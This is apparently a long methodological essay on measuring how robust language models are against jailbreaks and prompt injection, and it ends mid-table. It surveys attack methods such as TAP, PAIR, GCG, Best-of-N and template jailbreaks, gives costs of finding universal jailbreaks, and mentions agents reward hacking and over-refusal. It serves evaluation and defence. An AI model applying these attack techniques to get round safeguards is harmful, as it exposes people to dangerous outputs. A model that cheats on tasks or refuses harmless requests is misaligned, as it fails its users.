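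Governments have run joint tests mainly to improve their methods. In a pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran one model on two testing platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats involving agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

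South Korea and Singapore came closer to a reproducibility study. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work. The two institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and the main features of the agent, but each built its own test environment to see whether the difference affected the findings. The tasks did not include an attacker, so the test is a useful model for designing a robustness study but not evidence about robustness.

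### Why the results differ

Undisclosed settings are the easiest cause of differing results to fix, since publishing the code reveals most of them. Other causes are outside the tester's control. A company can update a hosted model between two tests or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the original measurement.

Providers may also place filters around a model. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of these for each other's tests, so an outsider with an ordinary account would have faced more protection and succeeded less often. Both success rates would be valid, but comparing them would be a mistake because the outsider would have tested the product with its usual filters, while the companies came closer to testing the model itself.

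Some evaluators can't run the test at all. Monteuuis and colleagues restricted their jailbreak tests to open-weight models because systematic attacks on a commercial one would probably violate the provider's terms. If a provider suspends an account halfway through a test, the tester has to decide how to score the remaining goals. Counting them as failed attacks can overstate the model's robustness, because someone with a second account might have achieved them. Companies can lose access too. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that same month over alleged violations of its terms.

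Human skill is the hardest cause of differing results to standardise. FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Familiarity with a model also helps, which OpenAI gives as one reason its results don't allow an exact comparison between its models and Anthropic's.

### What an interlaboratory comparison would need

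Metrologists measure this kind of disagreement directly. In an *interlaboratory comparison*, an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its portion several times without seeing the others' results and reports its values. The organiser then separates two sources of variation. The *repeatability standard deviation*, *s*_r, describes the spread of results within a laboratory, and *s*_L describes the spread between laboratories. Together they give the *reproducibility standard deviation*:

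*s*_R = √(*s*_r² + *s*_L²).

Two results from different laboratories should differ by less than about 2.8 × *s*_R in 95% of cases. If attack success rates have an *s*_r of 2 percentage points and an *s*_L of 5, then *s*_R is 5.4, and two laboratories' results for the same model could differ by 15 points. Two results from one laboratory should differ by less than about 5.5 points. In the earlier example of two email assistants with success rates of 12% and 18%, the six-point gap would suggest a real difference if one laboratory had tested both in the same way, but would be very weak evidence of one if the vendors had used different laboratories.

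The shared sample could again be an open-weight model, with fixed software and settings. To find out where disagreement arises, the organiser could run the comparison in four stages:

1. Every laboratory judges the same stored responses, which measures disagreement between judges.
2. Every laboratory sends the same finished attack prompts to its own copy of the model, which adds differences in software and hardware.
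3. Every laboratory runs the same attack program from new random seeds, which adds the attack's own randomness.
4. Every laboratory attacks the model in its own way with the same budget, which adds skill.

The comparison would also need more laboratories than most joint tests have had. With three laboratories, the 95% interval for *s*_L runs from about 0.5 to more than 6 times the estimate, even if sampling error within each laboratory is negligible; with ten, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times. For a hosted model, the provider would have to freeze the version, state which filters are active and agree not to suspend the testers' accounts.

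The fourth stage also needs a different analysis. When nine laboratories measure about 5 units of cholesterol and a tenth measures 9, the organiser suspects that the tenth made a mistake. But if nine laboratories achieve 5% of the goals and a tenth achieves 60%, the tenth may have the best attackers. If people confirm its successes, its result is the most informative of the ten, and an average of about 10% would understate what an attacker with that budget can do. The organiser should therefore report the highest confirmed rate, the share of goals that at least one laboratory achieved, and the spread.

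After all the laboratories have finished testing, they could exchange their successful attacks and rerun them. An attack that works in every laboratory reveals a weakness in the model, while one that works only in the laboratory that found it may depend on that laboratory's settings or on a response the model rarely gives.

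## Is the attacker's cost a better unit than a success rate?

In the American rating system for safes, a TL-30 rating means the door resisted skilled testers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. Cryptographers similarly state a *work factor*, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for rating language models in the same way.

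Success rates are least informative when attackers eventually succeed against nearly every model. In 2025 PRISM Eval ran its automated attacker against 41 models and achieved every goal tested on 37 of them, a success rate of 100%, but the number of attempts needed varied about 300-fold between models. If an attack takes two attempts on one model and 600 on another, the second model's provider has a much better chance of noticing the attacker and closing the account.

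A success rate is the share of goals an attacker achieves within a fixed budget, while the attacker's cost is the budget needed for a fixed result, such as achieving half of the goals. A reader can take either from the same ASR@N curve. The harder choice is what to count in the budget, because an attack can need few calls to the model but a lot of computation or human labour.

### Attempts and calls to the model

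Attempts are easy to count, but they can take different amounts of effort. Gray Swan reports that in its biological misuse test, the chance of a break within one attempt was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. That suggests about 16 attempts per success, but some attacks in the test were single messages and others were longer conversations.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts *target calls* instead. Each response the attacked model generates is one call, even a refusal. Every black-box attack must make these calls, and anyone can count them. Providers also limit them, since repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account.

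The team tested eleven published attacks on five models with 200 HarmBench goals, allowing at most 100 calls per goal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rewording attack TAP had achieved 60.5% of the goals after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5%. That nine-goal gap could be chance, but Best-of-N had clearly caught up.

Under a shared call limit, which model looks more robust depends on the attack. Best-of-N achieved 54.5% of the goals on GPT-4o and 71.0% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. TAP achieved 85.0% on GPT-4o and 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b.

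Counting calls to the target model also ignores the attacker's other work. ReNeLLM, the attack that needed the fewest calls, achieved 98.7% of the goals with an average of 3.9 calls. However, it uses a second model to rewrite each request, often several times, before sending it to the target. In a separate test on GPT-5, with a limit of 20 target calls, it made about 26 calls to the second model per goal. He and colleagues therefore report the two counts separately. They acknowledge that the number of target calls doesn't reflect the length of the messages, the price of the model or the labour of writing attack templates by hand.

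### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure all of an attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2 × *N* × *L* FLOPs to process *L* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The count includes the target, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

They ran three attacks (a set of fixed templates, PAIR and GCG) on HarmBench goals, with at most ten queries per goal. The table shows the average computation per goal, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the goals. The success rate after ten queries is in brackets.

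| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Not reached (36%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

Computation and success rate usually rank the models in the same order, but there are exceptions. GCG had a higher success rate on Qwen2.5 7B than on the SafeRL model, yet it needed more than twice as much computation on Qwen2.5 7B to achieve half of the goals.

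Part of that difference comes from the size of the models rather than their safeguards. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as the 0.5B version. But the 7B version is about 15 times as large, so each call to it takes about 15 times as much computation, which accounts for most of the increase. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists this attack. An attacker can also skip GCG and use the templates, which broke the 7B model with about a seventeenth of the computation.

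The SafeRL model is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. This made it more expensive to break with templates or PAIR but much easier to break with GCG, perhaps because the training used attacks written in ordinary language. With templates, breaking the model cost about five times as much for harassment as for cybercrime.

He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot calculate FLOPs for most commercial models, because the companies don't disclose the necessary details. They add that computation on the attacker's own machine cannot replace access to the target, which a provider can cut off. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the hardware, and a researcher can convert it into energy or money. FLOPs are therefore a good unit for experiments on open-weight models, but a poor one for a buyer comparing two commercial products.

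### Expert hours

The time an expert needs is the measure closest to a safe's rating, and it includes reading responses and thinking of new things to try. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the measure was the time testers took to find a universal jailbreak. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a record of which models its staff could break would have shown no progress.

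The 40-fold improvement applies only to certain types of request. Davies reports attack times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies points out that a model can therefore look very robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic text that users post online soon after its release. Attack times for the latest models also ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the provider.

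Hours are also a noisy measure. Suppose that each of the two times came from a single search, and that the testers were equally likely to succeed in any minute of it. Search times for two equally robust models would then differ by a factor of at least 42 in about 5% of comparisons. Skilled searches probably vary less than this, but only repeated searches by separate teams could show how much they vary. The testers also had six more months of practice when they attacked the later model, which biases the comparison against that model.

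### Money and FAR.AI's leaderboard

Money can combine calls, computation and labour in one figure, although the best-known example covers only what it costs to use the models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI estimated the price of a universal jailbreak for four commercial models in July 2026.

They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play framings, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, mostly adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million variants. The team tested 1,000 at random and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. No variant adapts to the model's replies. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

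The 360 goals cover five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical content, and the other half are simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each variant on eight goals per domain, then the promising ones on 24 more, and used all 72 only for variants that did well in both rounds.

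The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues divided the amount spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks found, which gave $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, and this average counts ten near-copies as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also made a second estimate, which is roughly

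cost = price per request × requests per variant × variants tried × redundancy.

The imagined attacker tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the remaining variants on up to 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. The redundancy factor is above 1 if the successful variants share many techniques. Suppose a request costs 3 cents, 10% of variants pass the first check, one variant in 100 is universal, and the redundancy factor is 2. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 requests per variant, so the estimated cost is 0.03 × 17.5 × 100 × 2 = $105.

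| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The two methods rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, lists Grok's lowest price as $24, for cyber, whereas the second method makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The announcement compares $58, from the first method, with $14,000, from the second, to show a more than hundredfold gap. If we use only the second method, the bound is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost in those domains and 24 to 46 times Gemini's.

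Errors in judging could hide some jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 human-labelled responses, FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it misses successes evenly, a variant must succeed on about 98% of the goals to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a variant that always worked would score only about 67%. These misses may partly explain why the team found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini, but they can't be the whole explanation. The team found ten for the older Grok 4.3, so the misses are probably not even. The providers' filters also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini before the model could answer.

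### Searches that end without a success

If attackers run out of money before they break a model, they know that breaking it would have cost them more than they spent, but not how much more. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They may know that a patient survived for at least five years, for example, but not for how long in total. Survival analysis is the set of methods for handling censored observations.

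The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, not the point at which FAR.AI's money ran out. It is calculated from a search that found no universal jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random variants is universal, then with 95% confidence no more than 0.3% of all variants are. An attacker drawing from the same collection would therefore need to try at least 334 on average, and the formula converts this into dollars. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because if 0.3% of variants are universal, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100.

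The $14,200 figure is doubtful. It is the same for all four models, although their prices differ, and for an attacker who drops weak variants after eight requests as for one who runs all 103 on every variant. If almost no variant passes the first eight requests, the formula implies that running all 103 costs about 13 times as much, so the two limits can't both be right. If $14,200 is correct for the attacker who runs every request, the limit for the one who drops weak variants is about $1,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still look stronger than the other two, but the evidence would no longer show a hundredfold gap.

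Other studies handle censoring in ways that can mislead. He et al. report the average number of target calls per goal and count every unachieved goal as 100 calls. For TAP on gpt-oss-120b, the average was 85.7. But 77.5% of the goals were never achieved, and the successful attacks took only about 36 calls on average, so the 85.7 mostly reflects the limit the testers chose. Ehghaghi et al. record the cost as infinite if an attack achieves fewer than half of the goals. GCG has an infinite cost on Qwen3 4B by this rule, although it was allowed only ten queries per goal and other researchers have run the same search for 500 steps.

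Suppose ten teams each spend up to 40 hours attacking a model. Six succeed, after 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 31 hours, and four fail. The successful teams averaged 13 hours, but this underestimates the average time needed to succeed because it ignores the failures. Counting each failure as 40 hours raises the average to about 24, which is still too low because the failed teams would have needed more than 40 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the correct estimate is the total time divided by the number of successes, or 239/6, which is about 40 hours.

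A *Kaplan–Meier curve*, the standard graph in survival analysis, doesn't assume a constant chance of success. Each time a team succeeds, the analyst calculates what share of the teams still working did not, and multiplies these shares together. The product up to any given time estimates the share of teams that would still be unsuccessful then. Here it falls to 50% at 20 hours, and that median doesn't depend on what would have happened after hour 40. If no team had succeeded, the tester could report the 400 hours of work and, assuming a constant chance, a 95% lower limit of about 133 hours on the average time to success.

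The method works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the chance of success. A fixed budget meets this condition, but the condition fails if a team gives up because it has run out of ideas, or if the provider suspends its account just as its attacks begin to work. In medicine every patient eventually dies, but a particular attack may never succeed against a model, so testers should not extend the curve to zero without evidence.

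### Can a cost stay valid?

The cost of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer put together. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The dollar figures also leave out the labour of building the toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that they are not market prices. But success rates depend on skill too, and the people who rate safes deal with this by specifying the testers and their tools. The claim that a named toolkit finds a jailbreak for about $160 is well defined, even though other attackers would pay more or less.

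Unlike a success rate, a dollar cost depends on prices. If a provider halves its charges, the cost of a jailbreak halves too, even though the safeguards are unchanged. Testers can solve this by publishing the number of calls and tokens behind the dollar figure, so readers can recalculate it at current prices. Automation is harder to correct for, since a program may soon do in minutes what took an expert seven hours. As with fixed test sets, repeating the test on an unchanged open-weight model would show how much of a fall in cost comes from better attackers.

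An attacker's cost, like a success rate, should be reported with the date it was measured, because a newly published method can greatly reduce the cost of breaking one model and barely change it for another. He et al. combined known techniques into a new attack and tested it with 20 calls per goal. It achieved 85% of the goals on GPT-5, where the best of four earlier attacks achieved 50%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the improvement was only from 43% to 46%.

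The first discovery also costs far more than later use. If someone spends $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the cost of discovery is $14.20 each. The usual reply is that sharing gives the defenders a chance to respond. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The cost of discovery is thus most relevant to an attacker who works alone, while the cost of reuse matters more for a jailbreak that is already circulating. (The industry's proposed severity ratings, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes, include how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.)

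Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness if attacks cost more than realistic attackers will pay. This is a good argument where the attacker gains little, as with spam or harassment. It is much weaker for mass-casualty weapons, because a well-funded group could easily afford $14,200. The argument also requires a lower limit on the cost of the best available attack, because an attacker can choose a cheaper method than the one that failed, and none of these tests provides that limit.

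## Can the results be combined into one score?

A tester who runs five attacks on goals from ten categories of harm gets 50 success rates for each model. Most readers would prefer one score. A score used for *ranking* only has to be better for the more robust model, but a *calibrated* score has to match how often attacks will succeed once people are using the model.

### What calibration would take

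Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days. If it rains on about 30 of them, the forecasts are calibrated. A second forecaster says 60% on days when the true chance is 30%, and 20% on days when it is 10%. These forecasts are badly calibrated, but they still rank the days correctly by chance of rain. A third forecaster lives in a town where it rains one day in five and says 20% every day. Those forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

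Meteorologists check forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains on 30% of days, a constant forecast of 30% scores

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21,

and a constant forecast of 60% scores 0.30. Lower is better, and the true frequency is the best constant forecast. We could grade a tester in the same way if the tester predicted, for example, that 2% of attempts to jailbreak a model would succeed over the next three months.

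The forecaster can look out of the window to see whether it rained, but checking the tester's prediction takes much more work. The company that runs the model would have to count failed attacks as well as successful ones, in the same unit as the test and on the same version of the model. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and 2% of attacks succeed, its staff would have to read about ten million random conversations to find 20 successes. A better plan is to read all the conversations that an automated monitor flags and a random 1% of the rest, counting each success in the random sample as 100. Reading only the flagged conversations could miss successes, because a jailbreak that works on the model may also get past the monitor. Nobody has the records needed for this check when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

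Public competitions are the closest substitute that outsiders can see, and they show how much it matters whether success is measured per attempt or per participant. In Gray Swan's November competition, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but only 26% of participants broke any model. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Successes were therefore concentrated among a minority of participants, presumably those with more skill or patience. A forecast of 2.8% per attempt could be perfectly calibrated and still give a poor idea of how many attackers will succeed.

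Unlike the weather, attackers may also react to a published forecast. If one model scores poorly, skilled attackers may switch to it, which would raise the attack success rate on that model and lower it on competing models. There is no field data to check current scores against, so they are best read as rankings.

### How current scores are built

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark measures the Resilience Gap, which is the drop in a model's safety score between plain requests and requests with a jailbreak. The safety score is 1 minus the share of responses that the benchmark's judge marks as unsafe.

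MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives an average gap of 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models in version 0.5, and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. The gap is smaller in the latest version, 1.0, at about 7.6 points, but that version covered only eight models and used different goals and a different judge, so the smaller gap is not evidence of progress.

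The gap is a poor way to rank models by safety. Suppose one model gives unsafe responses to 30% of plain requests and 32% of jailbreaks, and another gives them to 1% and 8%. The first model has the smaller gap, 2 points compared with 7, but the second is far safer on both plain requests and jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the gap the benchmark's ultimate score but also publishes the two underlying scores, which lets readers spot such cases.

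One advantage of subtraction is that a constant rate of false alarms cancels out. The judge in version 0.5 had a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%, according to MLCommons. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe responses that it misjudged, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail almost 30% of the time, but its gap would correctly be zero. Real gaps would still shrink by almost half, to 0.829 − 0.297, or 0.53, of their true size. All this assumes that the judge errs at the same rates with and without an attack.

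MLCommons also converts the scores into grades relative to reference systems. Three systems in version 0.5 got "Very Good", which MLCommons defines as somewhat better than the reference. An unchanged system's grade could therefore fall if MLCommons chose a stronger reference.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company of that name launched on December 1, 2026, has a different aim. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so the index also gives credit for answering harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five components. Four are adapted from public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the fifth is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The index combines two rates in a mean that gives refusals more weight. In its simplest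 form, such a mean is

score = *w* × refusal rate on harmful requests + (1 − *w*) × answer rate on harmless requests,

with *w* above one half.

With *w* = 2/3, for example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 86. A model that refuses 90% and answers 96% scores 92, although it lets through ten times as many harmful requests. The second model may well be the better product, but a reader who took the score as a measure of robustness would wrongly conclude that it is more robust. The type of mean also matters. A model that refuses everything still scores 67 with this formula, but it would score zero with a harmonic mean, which is very low whenever either rate is very low.

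The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models without safety filters. This is a reasonable threat model, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. The results are less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters.

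Gray Swan's tracker has a separate figure for each hazard. For chemical and biological misuse, the figure is the chance that an attacker breaks the model in one attempt, which is equivalent to ASR@1. The tracker also covers hazards without an attacker, such as *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The table shows results for three models from November 2026, and lower figures are always better.

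| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

### Weights, averages and the worst category

Anyone who wants to merge such figures has to decide how much each one counts. Take two imaginary models with these attack success rates:

| Model | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Harassment | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% on biological weapons |
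|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 22% | 12% | 5.0% |
| B | 10% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 9.4% |

B looks more robust with equal weights. A looks more robust if biological weapons get 80% of the weight and the other two categories get 10% each. The ranking changes when biological weapons get about 56% of the weight and the other two categories split the rest equally. A tester who averages over all goals has also chosen weights, because a category with twice as many goals counts twice as much.

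One way to justify the weights is to estimate the expected harm,

harm = *f*₁ × *r*₁ × *h*₁ + *f*₂ × *r*₂ × *h*₂ + …,

where, for each category, *f* is the number of attempts, *r* is the success rate and *h* is the average harm from a success. Each category's weight is then *f* × *h*. Suppose attempts to get help with biological weapons are 100 times rarer than attempts in either of the other categories, but a success does 1,000 times as much harm. Biological weapons then count ten times as much as each of the others, and A is ahead. If a success does only 100 times as much harm, all three count equally, and B is ahead. Estimates of the harm from a rare catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the formula makes the disagreement explicit without settling it.

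The choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking when every category puts the models in the same order. In Gray Swan's results, GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest figure in all three columns and Gemini 4 Neon the highest, so any weighted average of the three gives the same order, although the 0.4-point gap between the two OpenAI models on biological misuse could be chance. A tester can check for this agreement before arguing about weights. Agreement becomes rarer as the number of categories grows, because a single category with a different order breaks it.

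An average can also hide a severe weakness in one category. Suppose attacks succeed against model C 10% of the time in each of ten categories, while attacks on model D never succeed in nine categories and always succeed in the tenth. Both models average 10%, but if the tenth category is cyberattacks, a criminal can always get D's help with one.

Reporting the worst category solves this problem, because C scores 10% and D scores 100%. But the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true rate. Suppose a test has eleven categories with 24 goals each, as the latest MLCommons benchmark does, and the true success rate is 10% in every category. With one independent attempt per goal, the highest of the eleven measured rates will be about 20% on average. Splitting the categories more finely will raise the figure further for the same model. The worst category's score also doesn't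 change when the model improves in other categories.

A compromise is to square the rates, average them and take the square root, which gives higher rates more influence. C still scores 10%, but D scores 32%. But there is no obvious reason to square the rates rather than cube them, and few readers would know what the 32% meant.

The alternative is to publish the full profile. Cisco recommends that developers report success rates for each family of attacks with every release, and that somebody review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 points between test regimes. A profile would expose D immediately. It also lets readers apply their own weights. A company that runs an email assistant, for example, may care a lot about prompt injection and hardly at all about chemistry. But a profile with many rates makes it easy for people to pick the one that suits them. If two models are equally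 robust, comparing 50 rates at the usual 5% significance level will produce two or three apparent differences by chance.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A success rate usually counts every success once, whether the attacker gets an insult or a working cyberattack. Severity ratings are meant to capture the difference. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a rating for jailbreaks. According to Ferreira, it grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The rating is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much damage could follow.

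Anthropic had published a more detailed draft in July, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *capability gain*, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- *breadth*, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- *ease of weaponization*, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

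The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it.

Adding the scores makes sense if they work like logarithms, with each extra point multiplying the danger by the same factor on every axis. A jailbreak with scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 has the same total as one with 2, 1, 1 and 1, but the two may not be equally dangerous. The first gives experts a severe new capability but is very hard to find and use, while the second gives a more modest capability to many more people.

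Severity also depends on what other tools attackers have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been severe because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak today would give attackers no new capability because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity ratings should therefore be dated, since they can change even when the model does the same thing.

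Other proposals use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, another rating inspired by CVSS, gives weight to the number of models and vendors a jailbreak affects. A technique that breaks ten models but yields only information from public websites would score well on that criterion. Its capability gain would be close to zero, and so would its level on Anthropic's scale.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a software vulnerability. If so, the known limits of CVSS probably apply to jailbreak scores too. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it, yet organisations often use it to decide what to fix first. A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Those estimates can be calibrated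 so that attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% probability. A severity score can't be calibrated this way because it doesn't estimate a probability. Critics also object that CVSS converts labels such as "low" and "high" into numbers and calculates with them, although nobody has shown that the steps between labels are equal.

The rating may also depend on who assigns it, since a developer with a product to sell has a reason to prefer a low rating and a researcher hoping for a reward has a reason to prefer a high one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings.

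Even a perfect severity rating would describe a known jailbreak rather than the model. A model with no rated jailbreaks may be robust, or nobody may have looked very hard. Adding up the levels of a model's jailbreaks can also give a misleading score. Ten jailbreaks at CJS-1 add up to 10, while one at CJS-4 counts as only 4. But if each level is five times as serious as the one below, the CJS-4 jailbreak is more than twelve times as serious as the other ten combined. A tester could instead report the most severe jailbreak that a named team found within a fixed budget.

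### Is one score worth having?

The best argument for a single score is that developers otherwise choose their own tests. Röttger and colleagues, cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. A buyer can't compare two models if their developers report different benchmarks. A shared score also gives regulators and journalists something to cite. MLCommons makes a similar case for bringing developers, policymakers and the public together around one benchmark.

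A public ranking, such as FAR.AI's ranking by the cost of a jailbreak, also gives developers near the bottom a commercial reason to improve, which a table of 50 rates might not do.

A single score discards information, and headlines and sales brochures tend to quote only that score, without the weights behind it. Printing the profile underneath helps readers who look at both. Readers who see only a profile will weigh the categories in their heads, probably less consistently than a publisher would. Publishers also revise their weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) recently updated its Decision Index, which measures how well models make decisions, not how well they resist attacks. The update cut the weight of two benchmarks from 25% to 15% and of a third from 25% to 10%, and dropped a safety benchmark that had become too easy. The top three models are now within one point of each other, so another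 revision of that size could easily reorder them.

The other objection is that developers will train to the score. Private test items make it harder to train on the questions, and credit for harmless answers removes the incentive to refuse everything, but developers can still work on whichever category is easiest to improve. Model A's developer could cut its equally weighted average from 12% to 8%, the same as Model B's, by reducing the success rate for harassment from 22% to 10% and doing nothing about cyberattacks. That would be a real improvement, and rewarding it is fine if the weights reflect what people care about. But good results in easy categories can offset a serious weakness elsewhere.

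A publisher can prevent this by setting a maximum success rate for each category and giving an overall score only to models that stay within all of them. D would then get no score, despite its average of 10%. But this rule needs enough goals in each category. With one independent attempt at each of 24 goals and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still 11.7%. To show that a rate is below 5%, a tester would need at least 59 goals in that category, with no successes.

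## What should a robustness report state?

AI developers publish many of their robustness results in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Readers need to know what each figure in a card measures, how uncertain it is and which attacks the testers left out.

### A recent system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 1, covers prompt injection and jailbreaks aimed at hacking. Anthropic upgraded the model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the September card is still a useful example because it describes many tests. The table lists five of them.

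| Test | Attacks and budget | Judge | Safeguards | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Anthropic) | Automated attacker with up to 400 calls, eight runs per model | Automated check of the goal | On | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Hacking (Trajectory Labs) | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | Testers, then a review of transcripts | On | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
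| Prompt injection benchmark (Gray Swan) | 1,804 fixed attacks, up to 15 attempts | Not described | Partly on | ASR@15 of 1.0% |
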